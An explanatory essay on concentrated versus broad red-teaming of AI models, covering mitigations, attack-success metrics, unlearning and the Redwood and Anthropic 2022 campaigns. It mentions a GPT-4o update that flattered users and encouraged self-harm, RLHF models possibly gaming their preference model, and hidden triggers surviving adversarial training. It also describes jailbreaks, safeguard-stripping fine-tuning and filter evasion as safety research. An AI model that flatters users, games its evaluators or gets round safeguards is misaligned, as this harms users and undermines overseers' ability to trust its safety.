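# Does Concentrated Red-Teaming or Mitigation Reduce Harmful AI Capabilities More Reliably Than Broad Testing?

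## Concentrated effort and broad testing, and what each can change

Developers of large AI models test them before release for ways they could help someone do serious harm, such as building a biological weapon or breaking into a hospital's computers. They then try to make that help harder to get. Few people can do this work well, so a developer has to decide how to divide their time. With 1,000 hours of expert time, it could put every hour into one danger or give 50 hours to each of twenty. A *targeted campaign* concentrates work on one danger, failure or attack technique, while *broad testing* covers many of them with little effort on each.

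Much of this work is called *red-teaming*, which means testing a model by deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colour to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. The US National Security Agency applied the idea to computer security in the 1980s, and AI developers later adopted it from that field. How much a developer can do about the flaws a red team finds depends on how the model acquired its abilities.

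### Knowing a recipe and declining to give it

A language model is a neural network, made of many layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a *weight*. Developers set the weights in two main stages, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by over 100 independent experts published in February 2026. In pre-training, the network processes billions or trillions of examples of text and other content, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. In post-training, developers adjust the weights further, either by training on examples of the answers they want or by rewarding outputs that people prefer and penalising others.

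Models learn most of their core knowledge in pre-training, and this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*). Models usually learn to refuse certain requests in post-training.

Suppose a bakery wants to keep its walnut cake recipe private, but copies are already on the web, and a model pre-trained on those pages can write the recipe out. Its developer trains it to refuse, and it then refuses every request for the recipe, but the recipe can still be recovered from the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding by Jain and colleagues that such training typically adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that stay much the same, and that a little more training on a relevant task brings them back. A second developer deletes the recipe from the training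 text before pre-training, so its model never learns it. A third leaves the model unchanged and adds a filter that deletes any answer containing the recipe. A customer who makes one polite request won't get the recipe from any of the three systems.

These models differ in capability, willingness and access. Capability is what a model could do if nothing held it back. A capability that bears on serious harm is a *harmful capability*, whether or not the model normally shows it. Willingness is shorthand for how readily the model helps when asked, and implies nothing about motives. Access is what a particular user can get, given the filters and account rules around the model. The model trained to decline has the capability but lacks the willingness. The model that never saw the recipe lacks the capability. The filtered model has both, but its users lack access.

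The research organisation FAR.AI notes in *Red-Teaming & Evaluation*, a summary of its work, that a model must be both able and willing to persuade before it can talk anyone into a harmful belief. In February 2026 it reported that recent GPT and Claude models almost never complied with requests for persuasion on extreme topics such as radicalisation, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any of them. This shows a difference in willingness, not that the GPT and Claude models are less able to persuade.

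The distinction matters because the same test result can justify different decisions. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) covers four combinations of capability and refusal. If a model has dangerous capabilities but refuses reliably, the company may be able to offer it through its own servers, with restrictions, but should not release the weights. If it has no dangerous capabilities but refuses poorly, it may be safe to release now, though the weak refusals are a warning about the next, more capable model. If it has no dangerous capabilities and refuses reliably, either kind of release is probably fine, though no test is sure to reveal everything a model can do. If it has dangerous capabilities and refuses poorly, the company should not release it in any form until its safeguards are stronger.

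### Where a mitigation can act

A *mitigation* is any change meant to reduce harm, whether to the training data, the weights, the trained behaviour or the filters outside the model. How well each kind holds up depends on whether outsiders can access the weights. Many companies keep the weights on their own servers and let users send requests through an app or a programming interface. Others publish *open-weight models*, which anyone can download, run and retrain.

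Developers can remove dangerous text from the training data before the model learns from it. This is the mitigation that best survives publication of the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) explains that a downstream user cannot reactivate a capability that the model never learned. The user would have to find the missing material and train the model on it, which is mostly impossible when the weights are closed. But anyone who already has the dangerous information can paste it into a request, and O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use information supplied in this way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes data curation as a state-of-the-art method for making open models resist harmful retraining, but adds that nobody yet understands for which kinds of capability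 it works. The evidence that Casper and colleagues collect suggests that filtering is better at keeping out a whole field of science than at changing simple tendencies such as toxicity. Developers also have to identify the danger before pre-training, and if the filter misses something, they may have to train again from scratch.

Developers can instead try to remove knowledge from a finished model by changing its weights, a technique called *unlearning*. In the bakery's case, they would run further training designed to erase the walnut cake recipe and leave the other recipes intact. Users who can only send requests often can't get the recipe afterwards, but it tends to come back if someone with the weights retrains the model. Tse and colleagues argue that unlearning has so far obscured hazardous knowledge more than it has removed it.

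Trained behaviour comes from ordinary refusal training and from *adversarial training*, in which developers train the model on attacks that succeeded so that they stop succeeding. Even when the weights are closed, a user may get past it with a *jailbreak*, an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block. Some companies also let customers retrain a closed model through a paid service, and FAR.AI reported in 2023 that doing so with as few as 15 harmful examples, or 100 harmless ones, could remove core safeguards from GPT-4. With open weights, people can retrain a model without the company's permission, and Casper and colleagues count thousands of open text models that have been retrained specifically to disable their safeguards. Few users need the skill to do this themselves, because one competent team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone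 else to download.

A *safeguard classifier* is a separate model or probe that screens requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. Users of a closed model cannot switch the classifier off and have to evade it, unless they steal the weights or have help from an insider, which Bowen and colleagues consider realistic risks. If the model is open, users can run it without the classifier. Developers may still have reason to publish one with the weights, because it prevents accidents and deters unsophisticated misusers.

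So the effect of an hour of expert work depends on the setting. A hundred hours spent improving a filter may protect a closed model quite well but do almost nothing for an open one.

### From a flaw to a repair

Testing alone doesn't change the model. If a tester gets the walnut cake recipe by rewording the request and writes this up, the same rewording will still work for the next person until somebody changes the data, the weights, the behaviour or the filter.

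In many companies, someone other than the red team makes that change. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of people who do red-teaming, describes them guessing at risks, designing and running tests, and proposing mitigations, while engineers or a defending "blue team" build the defences. The hours budgeted for red-teaming may therefore include none for repair. Majumdar and colleagues consider red-teaming "merely a performative exercise" unless organisations track each finding, rank it by risk, fix it, and check that the fix has caused no new problem.

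Checking a repair takes two kinds of test. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends turning successful attacks into repeatable tests, which the developer runs again after each change. These tests catch an old flaw when it returns, but they cannot show whether the repair fixed the underlying problem or only blocked the tester's particular wording. To find that out, the developer needs a *held-out attack*, a kind of attack that nobody used when building the mitigation. The choice of attack can change the result greatly. FAR.AI reported in 2025 that an attack designed to defeat layered filters one at a time succeeded in 71% of catastrophic-risk scenarios, where conventional attacks had succeeded in none.

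AI systems need continued monitoring after release because their models, instructions and filters change. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) warns that findings from one point in time may no longer describe the updated system. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls for continuous red-teaming, with records of which version each result applies to.

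Monitoring a released model helps most when the developer can still act on the findings. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, because other people have copies on their own machines.

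All of this takes time from the same limited group of people, or from another limited group. Fifty hours spent on a danger may be enough to find several flaws but not to repair any of them properly.

### Arguments for depth

That shortage of hours is one argument for concentration. Another is that some flaws appear only to skilled testers who have time to learn from their failures. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI reports that jailbreaking expertise increased the number of *universal jailbreaks* it found in some models by an order of magnitude. A universal jailbreak is a reusable attack that works on most or all harmful requests in a domain, so missing one matters far more than missing one bad answer. A quick test of twenty dangers could miss such attacks in all twenty and still produce a reassuring report.

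Concentration also makes sense when one danger is plainly worse than the rest and the route to it is fairly clear. In 2025 several developers released models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. A report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, covers weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyber threats, and advanced autonomous behaviour such as AI systems that improve themselves. Spending as much testing time on rude replies as on these areas would be hard to defend. According to OpenAI's paper, automated testing can take over some of the work as it improves, freeing human testers for the highest-value areas.

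### Arguments for breadth

A targeted campaign finds problems only where somebody decided to look. New capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, and a developer that has committed all its testing hours to biology will probably learn about an unexpected danger elsewhere from its users. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the chip company NVIDIA 10% for how it incorporates red-teaming findings, because NVIDIA's approach covers only risks specified in advance. It proposes open-ended red-teaming and, when a new risk is found, reassessing the other areas that risk affects. Concentrating on some risks also means less attention to other known harms. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies' published safety frameworks tend to cover a subset of dangers, so unlawful surveillance and non-consensual intimate imagery get less emphasis.

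The other argument is that attackers choose where to attack. If the developer has guarded the recipe against every trick in English but never tested another language, an attacker will try another language. Majumdar and colleagues note that most testing remains limited to English. Attackers can also choose which model to use, since a user blocked by one company's safeguards can go to a competitor with weaker ones.

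This argument seems to apply more to techniques than to dangers. Someone who wants a particular kind of help will readily switch between ways of asking for it, but has less use for a different kind of help that happens to be unguarded. A concentrated campaign can account for this by testing for a single danger with as many methods as the team can think of. The case for testing many dangers then rests mostly on the first argument, that nobody has a complete list of them.

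The weight each side deserves is an empirical question, and direct comparisons are rare. A clean test would start with copies of one model and spend the same number of expert hours on one danger in some copies and on many in others. It would allow equal effort for repairs, then attack every copy with methods not used in the earlier work. Most of the evidence comes from separate cases that differ in the model, the danger, where the mitigation acted and what access attackers had, often all at once. When a concentrated effort did well in one of these cases, the reason may have been the concentration, or simply that the developer had a filter that outsiders could not remove.

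## How a reduction in harmful capability is measured

To determine whether a mitigation worked, researchers compare a model's scores before and after it. Most studies use the *attack success rate*, the share of attack attempts that obtain the harmful output. A *judge* classifies each output as a success or a failure. The judge is usually another language model, because having people read thousands of answers is slow and expensive. If a tester sends the bakery's model 200 disguised requests for the walnut cake recipe, and the judge finds the recipe in 30 of the answers, the attack success rate is 15%.

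*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) found at least nine different test set-ups in earlier papers, which made their attack success rates almost impossible to compare. It introduced a standard test with 510 harmful behaviours in seven categories, from cybercrime to harassment, and used it to run 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences. Every model was vulnerable to at least one attack, but no attack worked on all the models. *HarmBench* also fixed the length of the answers, because length alone could change the success rate by up to 30% under older scoring methods, and reserved 410 of the behaviours for the final test so that nobody would tune a defence to them.

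HarmBench covers a broad range of behaviours, so its average can hide a serious failure. A model that fails on 10 of the 510 behaviours has a failure rate of about 2%, whether those ten involve insulting messages or chemical weapons. A plain attack success rate also counts a vague answer the same as a complete one, which is a reason to rate jailbreaks by severity as well.

### One try or a thousand

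Many studies count a request as broken if at least one attempt succeeds, but they allow different numbers of attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a paper that reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. The first figure was based on the best of 392 answers to each request, and the second on a single answer to each.

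The advantage of extra tries is easy to calculate. If each independent try succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and all n tries fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each try has a 0.1% chance of success, 1,000 independent tries have about a 63% chance of producing at least one success. If each has a 1% chance, 392 tries are enough for a 98% chance. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests 50 times each to an older model, Llama 2 7B Chat, which they had set to give more varied answers. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 more elaborate methods, though it used a different judge.

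When p differs between requests, applying the formula to the average p overstates the success rate. Suppose half the requests have p = 0.2% and the other half can never succeed. The average is still 0.1%, but 1,000 tries at each request will break only about 43% of them. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this variation by assuming that the values of p follow a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. When n is large, the share of requests still unbroken then falls roughly in proportion to n^(−α). If α is 0.4, ten times as many tries will cut that share by a factor of about 2.5. Using 100 tries per request, the method predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

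They also found that the ranking of attacks can reverse with repeated tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack did worse than another on a single try but was ahead by the fifteenth. A developer who looks only at single-try rates could fix the less important weakness first.

### Judges that disagree

All these rates depend on the judge. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, gave eight judges the same 900 answers and the same instructions, and the share they marked as harmful compliance ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. In a second set of 900 answers, one small judge found no compliance, while the reference judge found 128 cases. The two still agreed on 78% of the answers because most were obvious refusals. The small judge had labelled most of the 128 cases as evasive, and many of them were framed as fiction or history. *MultiBreak* (2026) reports that two newer judges also gave success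 rates that differed by about 30% on two of the models it covers.

Judges can also label harmless answers as harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 human labels and found that automated judges did little better than chance on answers to attacks. On one model, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after correction for false alarms. Taking a vote among judges does not reliably fix this, because the judges were nearly unanimous but wrong on some behaviours.

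The near-chance figure applies to hard cases. People labelled only answers that a first judge had flagged as harmful, so the sample contains few easy refusals and none of the harmful answers that the judge missed. The labellers also scored whether the model tried to comply, and could count instructions that would fail in practice as harmful. This is closer to a measure of willingness than of capability, since a model that invents wrong instructions counts as broken even if it never knew the correct ones.

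A judge's errors do the most damage to a comparison when they differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues express the expected success rate as

(share of harmful answers the judge catches) × α + (share of harmless answers it wrongly flags) × (1 − α)

where α now stands for the true success rate. Take two models with a true rate of 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. If it catches 90% of the first model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of the harmless ones, it will report 60%. If the figures for the second model are 76% and 16%, it will report 46%. The second model looks safer and isn't. A mitigation that changes only the style of a model's answers could produce the same illusion of progress.

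### Why testing gives only a lower bound

Even a perfect judge can score only the attacks that somebody tried. For serious harm, *worst-case success* matters more. This is the success rate of the best attack that exists, whether or not anyone has found it. Nobody can measure it by trying every possible attack. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that there are vastly more possible strings of 20 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) than particles in the known universe. The worst behaviour that testers find is therefore a lower bound on the true worst case, and further testing can only raise that bound.

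Random testing does give an upper bound, but on a different quantity, the probability that an event occurs in a single trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, explains the "rule of three": if an event never occurs in n trials, and n is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. The rule follows from the formula above, since setting (1 − p)^n equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

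A tester who makes 1,000 random tries without a success can therefore put p below about 0.3%. But if p were 0.3%, another 1,000 tries would have a 95% chance of at least one success, and Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that deployed models process billions of requests a day. They estimate how likely each test request is to produce the harmful output, then extrapolate from the ten highest estimates. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk across 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual risk in 86% of misuse cases. The method assumes that later requests come from the same source as the tested ones.

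An *adaptive attacker*, who studies the defence and changes the attack in response, breaks that assumption. The rule of three then can't limit the estimated chance of a successful attack, because failed attempts of one kind are evidence only about further attempts of the same kind. For example, FAR.AI's attack got through layered filters where conventional attacks had failed.

Che and colleagues propose testing models under harsher conditions than developers expect in use, as engineers do with buildings. They use *tampering attacks*, which change a model's weights or internal activations instead of its input. The strongest tampering attacks generally drew out more harmful capability than the input attacks held out for comparison, so they give a more cautious estimate, though not a guarantee. For a closed model with well-protected weights, the estimate may be too cautious.

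### The cost of an attack and the cost of a safeguard

Success rates don't measure how hard an attack was to find. A developer can instead record the expert hours, or the dollars in pay and prizes, that a team needs to find its first universal jailbreak. This measure is more useful to the developer of a closed model, because a safeguard that takes months to defeat will stop most people who try.

The measure is noisy, however, because it depends on a single event. A lucky tester may succeed quickly, and a less skilled team may need ten times as long as a better one. If nobody succeeds, the developer learns only that a jailbreak takes more effort than the testers put in. The rule of three carries over to hours if the chance of success is constant, so 400 hours without a universal jailbreak are consistent with a rate of up to 0.0075 per hour, or one every 133 hours. The measure also covers only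 the effort of the first person to find a jailbreak, since others can reuse it once it is published. An attacker who needs one particular answer may not need a universal jailbreak at all.

Safeguards can also block harmless requests, which are called *false refusals*. If the bakery's filter deleted every answer that contains the word "walnut", its attack success rate would probably be close to zero, but customers with a nut allergy would get no help. Even a false refusal rate of 0.5% means 5,000 blocked requests a day if users send a million harmless ones. An average can also hide which users are affected. A filter for biological weapons will rarely block someone who wants a poem, but it may block a microbiology student every day.

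Counting refusals doesn't measure whether the remaining answers have become worse, so Che and colleagues tested general knowledge and conversation as well as hazardous knowledge. Two of the eight unlearning methods they tried left models that often struggled with basic fluency. Such a model may score well on a safety test because it can no longer write a useful answer to anything.

### Testing before and after

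Bowen and colleagues argue that companies should report tests from both before and after mitigation. The "before" version should refuse nothing, so that the test measures capability. Developers often mix safety training with other post-training, in which case no such version exists and they have to build one. The "after" version is what users get, with its trained refusals and filters. Bowen and colleagues surveyed company reports in early 2025 and found that few companies had published both kinds of result, though OpenAI had for its o1 model.

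*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, FAR.AI's short version of the proposal, applies the idea to four models of that period. On a test of weapons-relevant chemistry knowledge, o1 and GPT-4o both scored between 70% and 75%. When FAR.AI rewrote the questions as openly dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with 50% of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also complied with fewer than 15% but scored only 55% on knowledge, so both measurements are needed to tell the three models apart. The results illustrate the method but are not a verdict on the models, because FAR.AI had no access to unmitigated versions and measured knowledge with questions mild enough to avoid refusals.

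If testers fail to draw out everything the model can do before mitigation, they will underestimate the mitigation's effect. If they fail to find the best attack after mitigation, they will overestimate it.

### Hidden knowledge and missing knowledge

A large drop between the two tests still leaves open whether the knowledge has gone. To find out, researchers attack the mitigated model, often by retraining it, and see how much of the drop they can undo. *Relearning* is the return of suppressed knowledge after further training. The *recovered share* is

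(score after attack − score after mitigation) / (original score − score after mitigation)

Suppose the bakery's model answers 70% of questions about its recipes correctly, unlearning cuts this to 30%, and retraining brings it back to 60%. Retraining has then recovered 30 of the 40 lost percentage points, or 75%. The share is measured against the original drop, so when that drop is small, an ordinary fluctuation of a few points can change the share greatly.

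*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) uses a different ratio, the "Recovery Rate". It divides the mitigated model's accuracy after retraining by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining, because retraining may improve the original too. But a model without the knowledge will still score about 25% on questions with four options, so the ratio stays well above zero even when the knowledge is completely gone.

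*Recovery cost* is the number of training steps, or the amount of data or compute, that an attacker needs to restore the score. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) found that retraining on unrelated web text restored the lost biology scores, usually within 100 steps. Che and colleagues needed 16 steps or fewer to undo the unlearning methods they tested. One step may use four examples or four thousand, so a study should also report the data and compute used.

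Both measures are hard to interpret without a control model that never had the knowledge, because retraining can teach a model new things as well as bring back old ones. If the attacker retrains the bakery's model on a shelf of baking books, a model that never saw the recipes will improve too. The mitigated model rose from 30% to 60%. If the control rose from 30% to 55% after the same retraining, only about 5 of the mitigated model's 30 points would be evidence of knowledge left in its weights. If the control stayed at 30%, all 30 points would be evidence of remaining knowledge.

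The number of retraining steps a model needs to recover a capability should also be compared with a control. Recovery in a hundred steps is alarming if the control needs 10,000 to reach the same score. If the control also needs a hundred, the unlearning may have worked perfectly and the subject may just be quick to learn. That explanation is less likely when the retraining text is unrelated, since web pages about other subjects should teach a model little biology, but a control would still be needed to confirm this. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) includes a control, a "gold standard" model trained on filtered data, and compares its relearning with that of the suppressed models. Such a control is expensive because it requires training another model from scratch.

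### Dividing 1,000 hours

The same arithmetic helps in choosing between depth and breadth. In an example with invented numbers, ten domains each contain one flaw, and an expert working in a domain finds its flaw at a constant rate of 0.005 per hour. The chance that the expert has found it after t hours is 1 − e^(−0.005t).

If ten domains each contain one flaw that takes an average of 200 hours to find, a team that spends 100 hours on each domain has a 39% chance of finding each flaw and should expect to find about 3.9 of them. A team that spends all 1,000 hours on one domain has a 99% chance of finding its flaw but finds none of the others. Broad testing therefore finds more flaws, while concentrated testing gives more assurance about one domain. If testers find nothing in a domain after 1,000 hours, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the rate of finding flaws there at about 0.003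 per hour. If they find nothing after 100 hours, the limit is 0.03, which still allows for a flaw that takes an average of 33 hours to find.

Returns diminish quickly in this model. The first 100 hours in a domain add 39 percentage points to the chance of finding the flaw, and the last 100 of the 1,000 add less than half a point. Most of the advantage of broad testing comes from these diminishing returns, and it depends on the flaws being fairly easy to find.

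| Assumption | Expected flaws found, 100 hours on each domain | Expected flaws found, 1,000 hours on one domain |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 3.9 | 0.99 |
| Each flaw ten times harder to find | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| No finds in the first 50 hours in a domain, while testers learn | 2.2 | 0.99 |
| One flaw shared by all ten domains | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Broad testing loses nearly all of its advantage when flaws are hard to find. If all ten domains share a single flaw, an hour of testing in any domain helps to find it, and a repair made in one domain may protect the other nine. However, the concentrated team would not know whether the repair protected the other domains unless it tried the attack there.

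The best way to divide testing hours also depends on how severe the flaws are. Suppose the flaw in one domain is k times as harmful as each of the others, and each approach is scored by the total harm of the flaws it finds. Putting every hour into the worst domain beats an even spread once k exceeds about 5.9. At k = 6, an even spread scores 5.9 and full concentration scores 6.0, but spending about 420 hours on the worst domain and 64 on each of the others scores 7.7. Under these assumptions, a developer should give the worst domain several times an equal share of the hours and keep some for the rest.

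Adding up harm this way may be wrong if the attacker will use any flaw that remains. The team that spreads its effort evenly finds all ten flaws only about once in 11,000 attempts, and the team that fully concentrates its effort never finds them all. The example also ignores repair, which would use some of both teams' hours.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

A real comparison would replace these invented rates with measured ones. For the comparison to be fair, both teams would need copies of the same model, the same kind of access, and equal hours for testing and repair. Their budgets for compute and prize money would also have to match, or one team could buy more help. The organisers would assign testers at random so that the best jailbreakers did not all end up on one team.

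Afterwards, fresh attackers would test every copy, ideally without knowing which team had worked on it. They would use held-out attacks, with the same number of tries and amount of time for each copy. The tests would have to cover all the dangers, because testing only biology would favour a team that had spent its whole budget on biology. The organisers would need to fix the severity weights in advance for the same reason. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's accuracy separately for each system and attack method, which here would mean checking the judge against human labels on each copy.

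The copies also have to be equally useful. Either team could lower its attack success rate by blocking more requests, so the organisers might require every copy to stay below the same false refusal rate and keep the same score on ordinary tasks. They would also repeat the attacks some months later and after any update to the model or its filters. A result from the first week covers only the techniques that attackers knew then, and the protection from a broad programme and a concentrated one may weaken at different rates.

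## Two red-teaming campaigns of 2022, one narrow and one broad

Two campaigns from 2022 come close to the extremes of concentrated and broad testing, although nobody designed them to be compared. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked for many months to eliminate a single kind of failure. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, paid 324 people to attack its models in almost any way they liked. The models were weak by present standards, but both teams used what they found to develop fixes, and both published enough detail to show where the work fell short.

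### Redwood's injury filter

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) wanted a system that never fails in one specified way, because a single failure by a powerful AI system could be catastrophic. They used fictional injuries as a harmless stand-in for catastrophe. A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth, which was not supposed to introduce a new injury to any person or animal. Anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut counted as an injury, including illness and death.

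In the narrow campaign, researchers trained a second, smaller model to filter the story-writing model's output. The filter estimated the probability that a sentence contained an injury. If the estimate was above about 0.2%, the system discarded the sentence and generated another, up to 100 times. This safeguard classifier did not change the story-writing model's own abilities.

At the very strict threshold of 0.2%, the filter rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences. That would ruin most chatbots, but it caused almost no loss of quality here because the story-writing model could continue the story in another way. People preferred filtered sentences to unfiltered ones 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality. Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of the system's reliability to this strictness and do not claim that other tasks would allow it.

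### Attack, label, retrain

The team then improved the filter by adversarial training. The basic loop is to attack the current model, have people check which attacks succeeded, add the labelled examples to the training data, train a new model and attack again. Redwood ran three rounds, each with a different kind of attack.

The first filter learned from 166,210 labelled passages. In the first round, contractors wrote passages by hand and could see the filter's score for each one. They submitted those that described an injury but scored below 5%, which added 1,492 passages to the training data. In the second round, the language model GPT-3 reworded the contractors' passages, and people labelled the versions the filter had accepted. Checking a passage is much quicker than writing one, so this round added 12,514 passages.

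For the third round, the team built a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the score and suggested replacements, ranked by how much each would lower it. Contractors used the tool to edit passages that already contained injuries and added 4,904 more attack passages. Each time the team added attack passages, it removed as many ordinary ones, so that every filter learned from the same amount of data.

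Contractors attacked the filters without knowing which one they had, to test how hard each was to defeat. Other contractors confirmed that the successful passages contained injuries. The team also had people label 100,033 new passages not written as attacks, to measure failures in ordinary use. The results are below, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Measure | First filter | Final filter |
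|---|---|---|
| Minutes to find a failure, with the tool | 13 (12–14) | 26 (24–29) |
| Minutes to find a failure, without the tool | 20 (16–24) | 44 (31–67) |
| Injuries per 100,000 ordinary outputs | 3.0 (0–7.0) | 2.2 (0–5.6) |
| Harmless sentences rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |

Adversarial training doubled the search time but had no detectable effect on ordinary failures. The first and final filters each missed 2 of the 2,447 injuries in the ordinary passages. With so few misses, even 100,000 labelled passages are too few to show whether the true rate rose or fell. About 2.4% of unfiltered sentences contained an injury, and ordinary training and a strict threshold had already cut that rate by a factor of roughly 800 before anyone attacked the first filter.

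The gain in search time carried over somewhat from one kind of attack to another. Ziegler and colleagues found that defeating each successive filter with the tool took longer, even for the two filters that had not trained on passages made with it. The final filter also caught most of the attacks that contractors had aimed at earlier filters. Attacks aimed at the final filter worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, which suggests that training had missed most of the remaining weaknesses rather than created them.

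### The later, gloomier account

Most of the failures contractors found in the final filter were mild or ambiguous. In one, a character remarks that somebody made cutting a throat look easy the day before. One researcher rated ten passages per filter, without knowing which filter each had fooled, and judged those that fooled the later filters less severe. This looked like progress until another member of the team used the tool for about an hour and got the final filter to accept a passage in which a character unmistakably dies.

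Ziegler told Filan (2022), in episode *17* of the podcast AXRP, that the results were "a little bit disappointing" because the team had hoped for a far lower failure rate. He was more critical in a September 2022 follow-up, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, posted under his username, dmz (2022). He wrote that Redwood's original blog post had been too positive and had given "a misleading impression of how much we accomplished". A colleague had since spent about 40 minutes with the tool and produced another passage describing an explicit death, to which the filter assigned a 0.10% chance of being an injury.

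The follow-up also reports that the filter had barely learned from the attack passages. With a 50% cut-off instead of the strict threshold, it would have accepted more than 99% of a separate set of passages made with the tool, most of which people had judged injurious. Ziegler suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the filter recognising the style of the contractors' attacks. If so, it had become more likely to reject one kind of writing without becoming much better at detecting injuries.

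Ziegler blamed several choices that another team could make differently. Redwood had told contractors to push the score as low as they could while keeping an injury in the passage, so they wrote borderline cases and the filter rarely trained on blatant ones. Many contractors found a simple trick and repeated it, because the team updated the filter only once while contractors were using the tool. The filter was also small. Ziegler therefore thought the project had shown only that adversarial training does not succeed easily, not that it fails.

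### Is a longer search the same as reliability?

At 26 minutes per failure, a contractor with the tool would still find about 18 failures in an eight-hour day, compared with 37 before training. For one failure to take a working year of 2,000 hours to find, the defenders would need to double the search time about twelve more times, and the campaign offers no evidence that the second doubling would be as easy as the first.

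The attackers also improved, and a fairly simple software tool offset most of the benefit of three rounds of training. A contractor needed 20 minutes to defeat the first filter without the tool and 26 minutes to defeat the final filter with it.

Search time is still a useful measure for a closed model, and Redwood's figures may understate the work a real attacker would face. Contractors could see the filter's exact score after every edit and write the final sentence themselves instead of getting the story-writing model to produce it. An outsider using a closed system would normally have neither advantage.

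Reliability means that failures are very rare in every situation the system will meet, but search time measures only how quickly particular people found particular failures. In the interview with Filan, Ziegler connected the ordinary failure rate and search time to different ways a model might misbehave. If a model fails at random, very rarely, the failures would show up in the ordinary failure rate if the sample were large enough. If it fails only in unusual circumstances, the failures might never show up there, so somebody has to search for those circumstances. The search can miss them too, and later experiments found that hidden triggers can survive adversarial training. The campaign produced a filter that was harder to defeat, but not reliable in the sense Redwood had intended.

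### Anthropic's crowd

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues took almost the opposite approach in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). They recruited 324 people in the United States, mostly through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and asked them to talk to an AI assistant and make it behave badly. Workers received a short list of example topics but chose their own, and Anthropic deliberately did not define "harmful". Anthropic published the resulting 38,961 attacks so that others could study them and use them to build safeguards.

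After each message, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one, which gave the attacker two chances per turn. To reduce harmful replies, Anthropic used these choices to train a *preference model*, a separate model that scores how harmless a reply is. The training data came from attacks on the largest model protected only by a prompt, which is why that model received 17,739 of the attacks.

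The workers attacked four types of assistant, each in three sizes, from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters. The plain model had no safety measures. The prompted model's input began with 14 example conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The third type used *rejection sampling*: it generated 16 replies and showed the worker the two that the preference model rated least harmful, which is close to Redwood's design. Anthropic trained the fourth type with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which here meant adjusting the model's parameters so that its replies earned higher scores from the preference model.

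Models that used rejection sampling were the hardest to attack, although they often stayed harmless by being evasive. The prompted models were no harder to attack than the plain ones. This surprised Anthropic, because the prompt had worked in its earlier tests with fixed questions. The result is a good argument for using live attackers, who can change their approach when a first attempt fails.

The best-known result is that the RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, according to the preference model's scores, while the other three types showed no trend. However, the workers' ratings of their own success, on a scale from 0 to 4, showed no clear trend with size for any type.

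This disagreement matters because the RLHF models had been trained to earn high scores from the same preference model that was then used to evaluate them. The larger models may simply have become better at earning high scores, or they may have become safer in a way that the workers' ratings were too noisy to show. When three reviewers reread 1,000 of the conversations, their agreement with one another and with the original worker was only 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. It rose to 0.49 when the ratings were reduced to success or failure. The claim that RLHF models become safer with scale therefore rests only on the preference model's scores, which are the less independent of the two measures.

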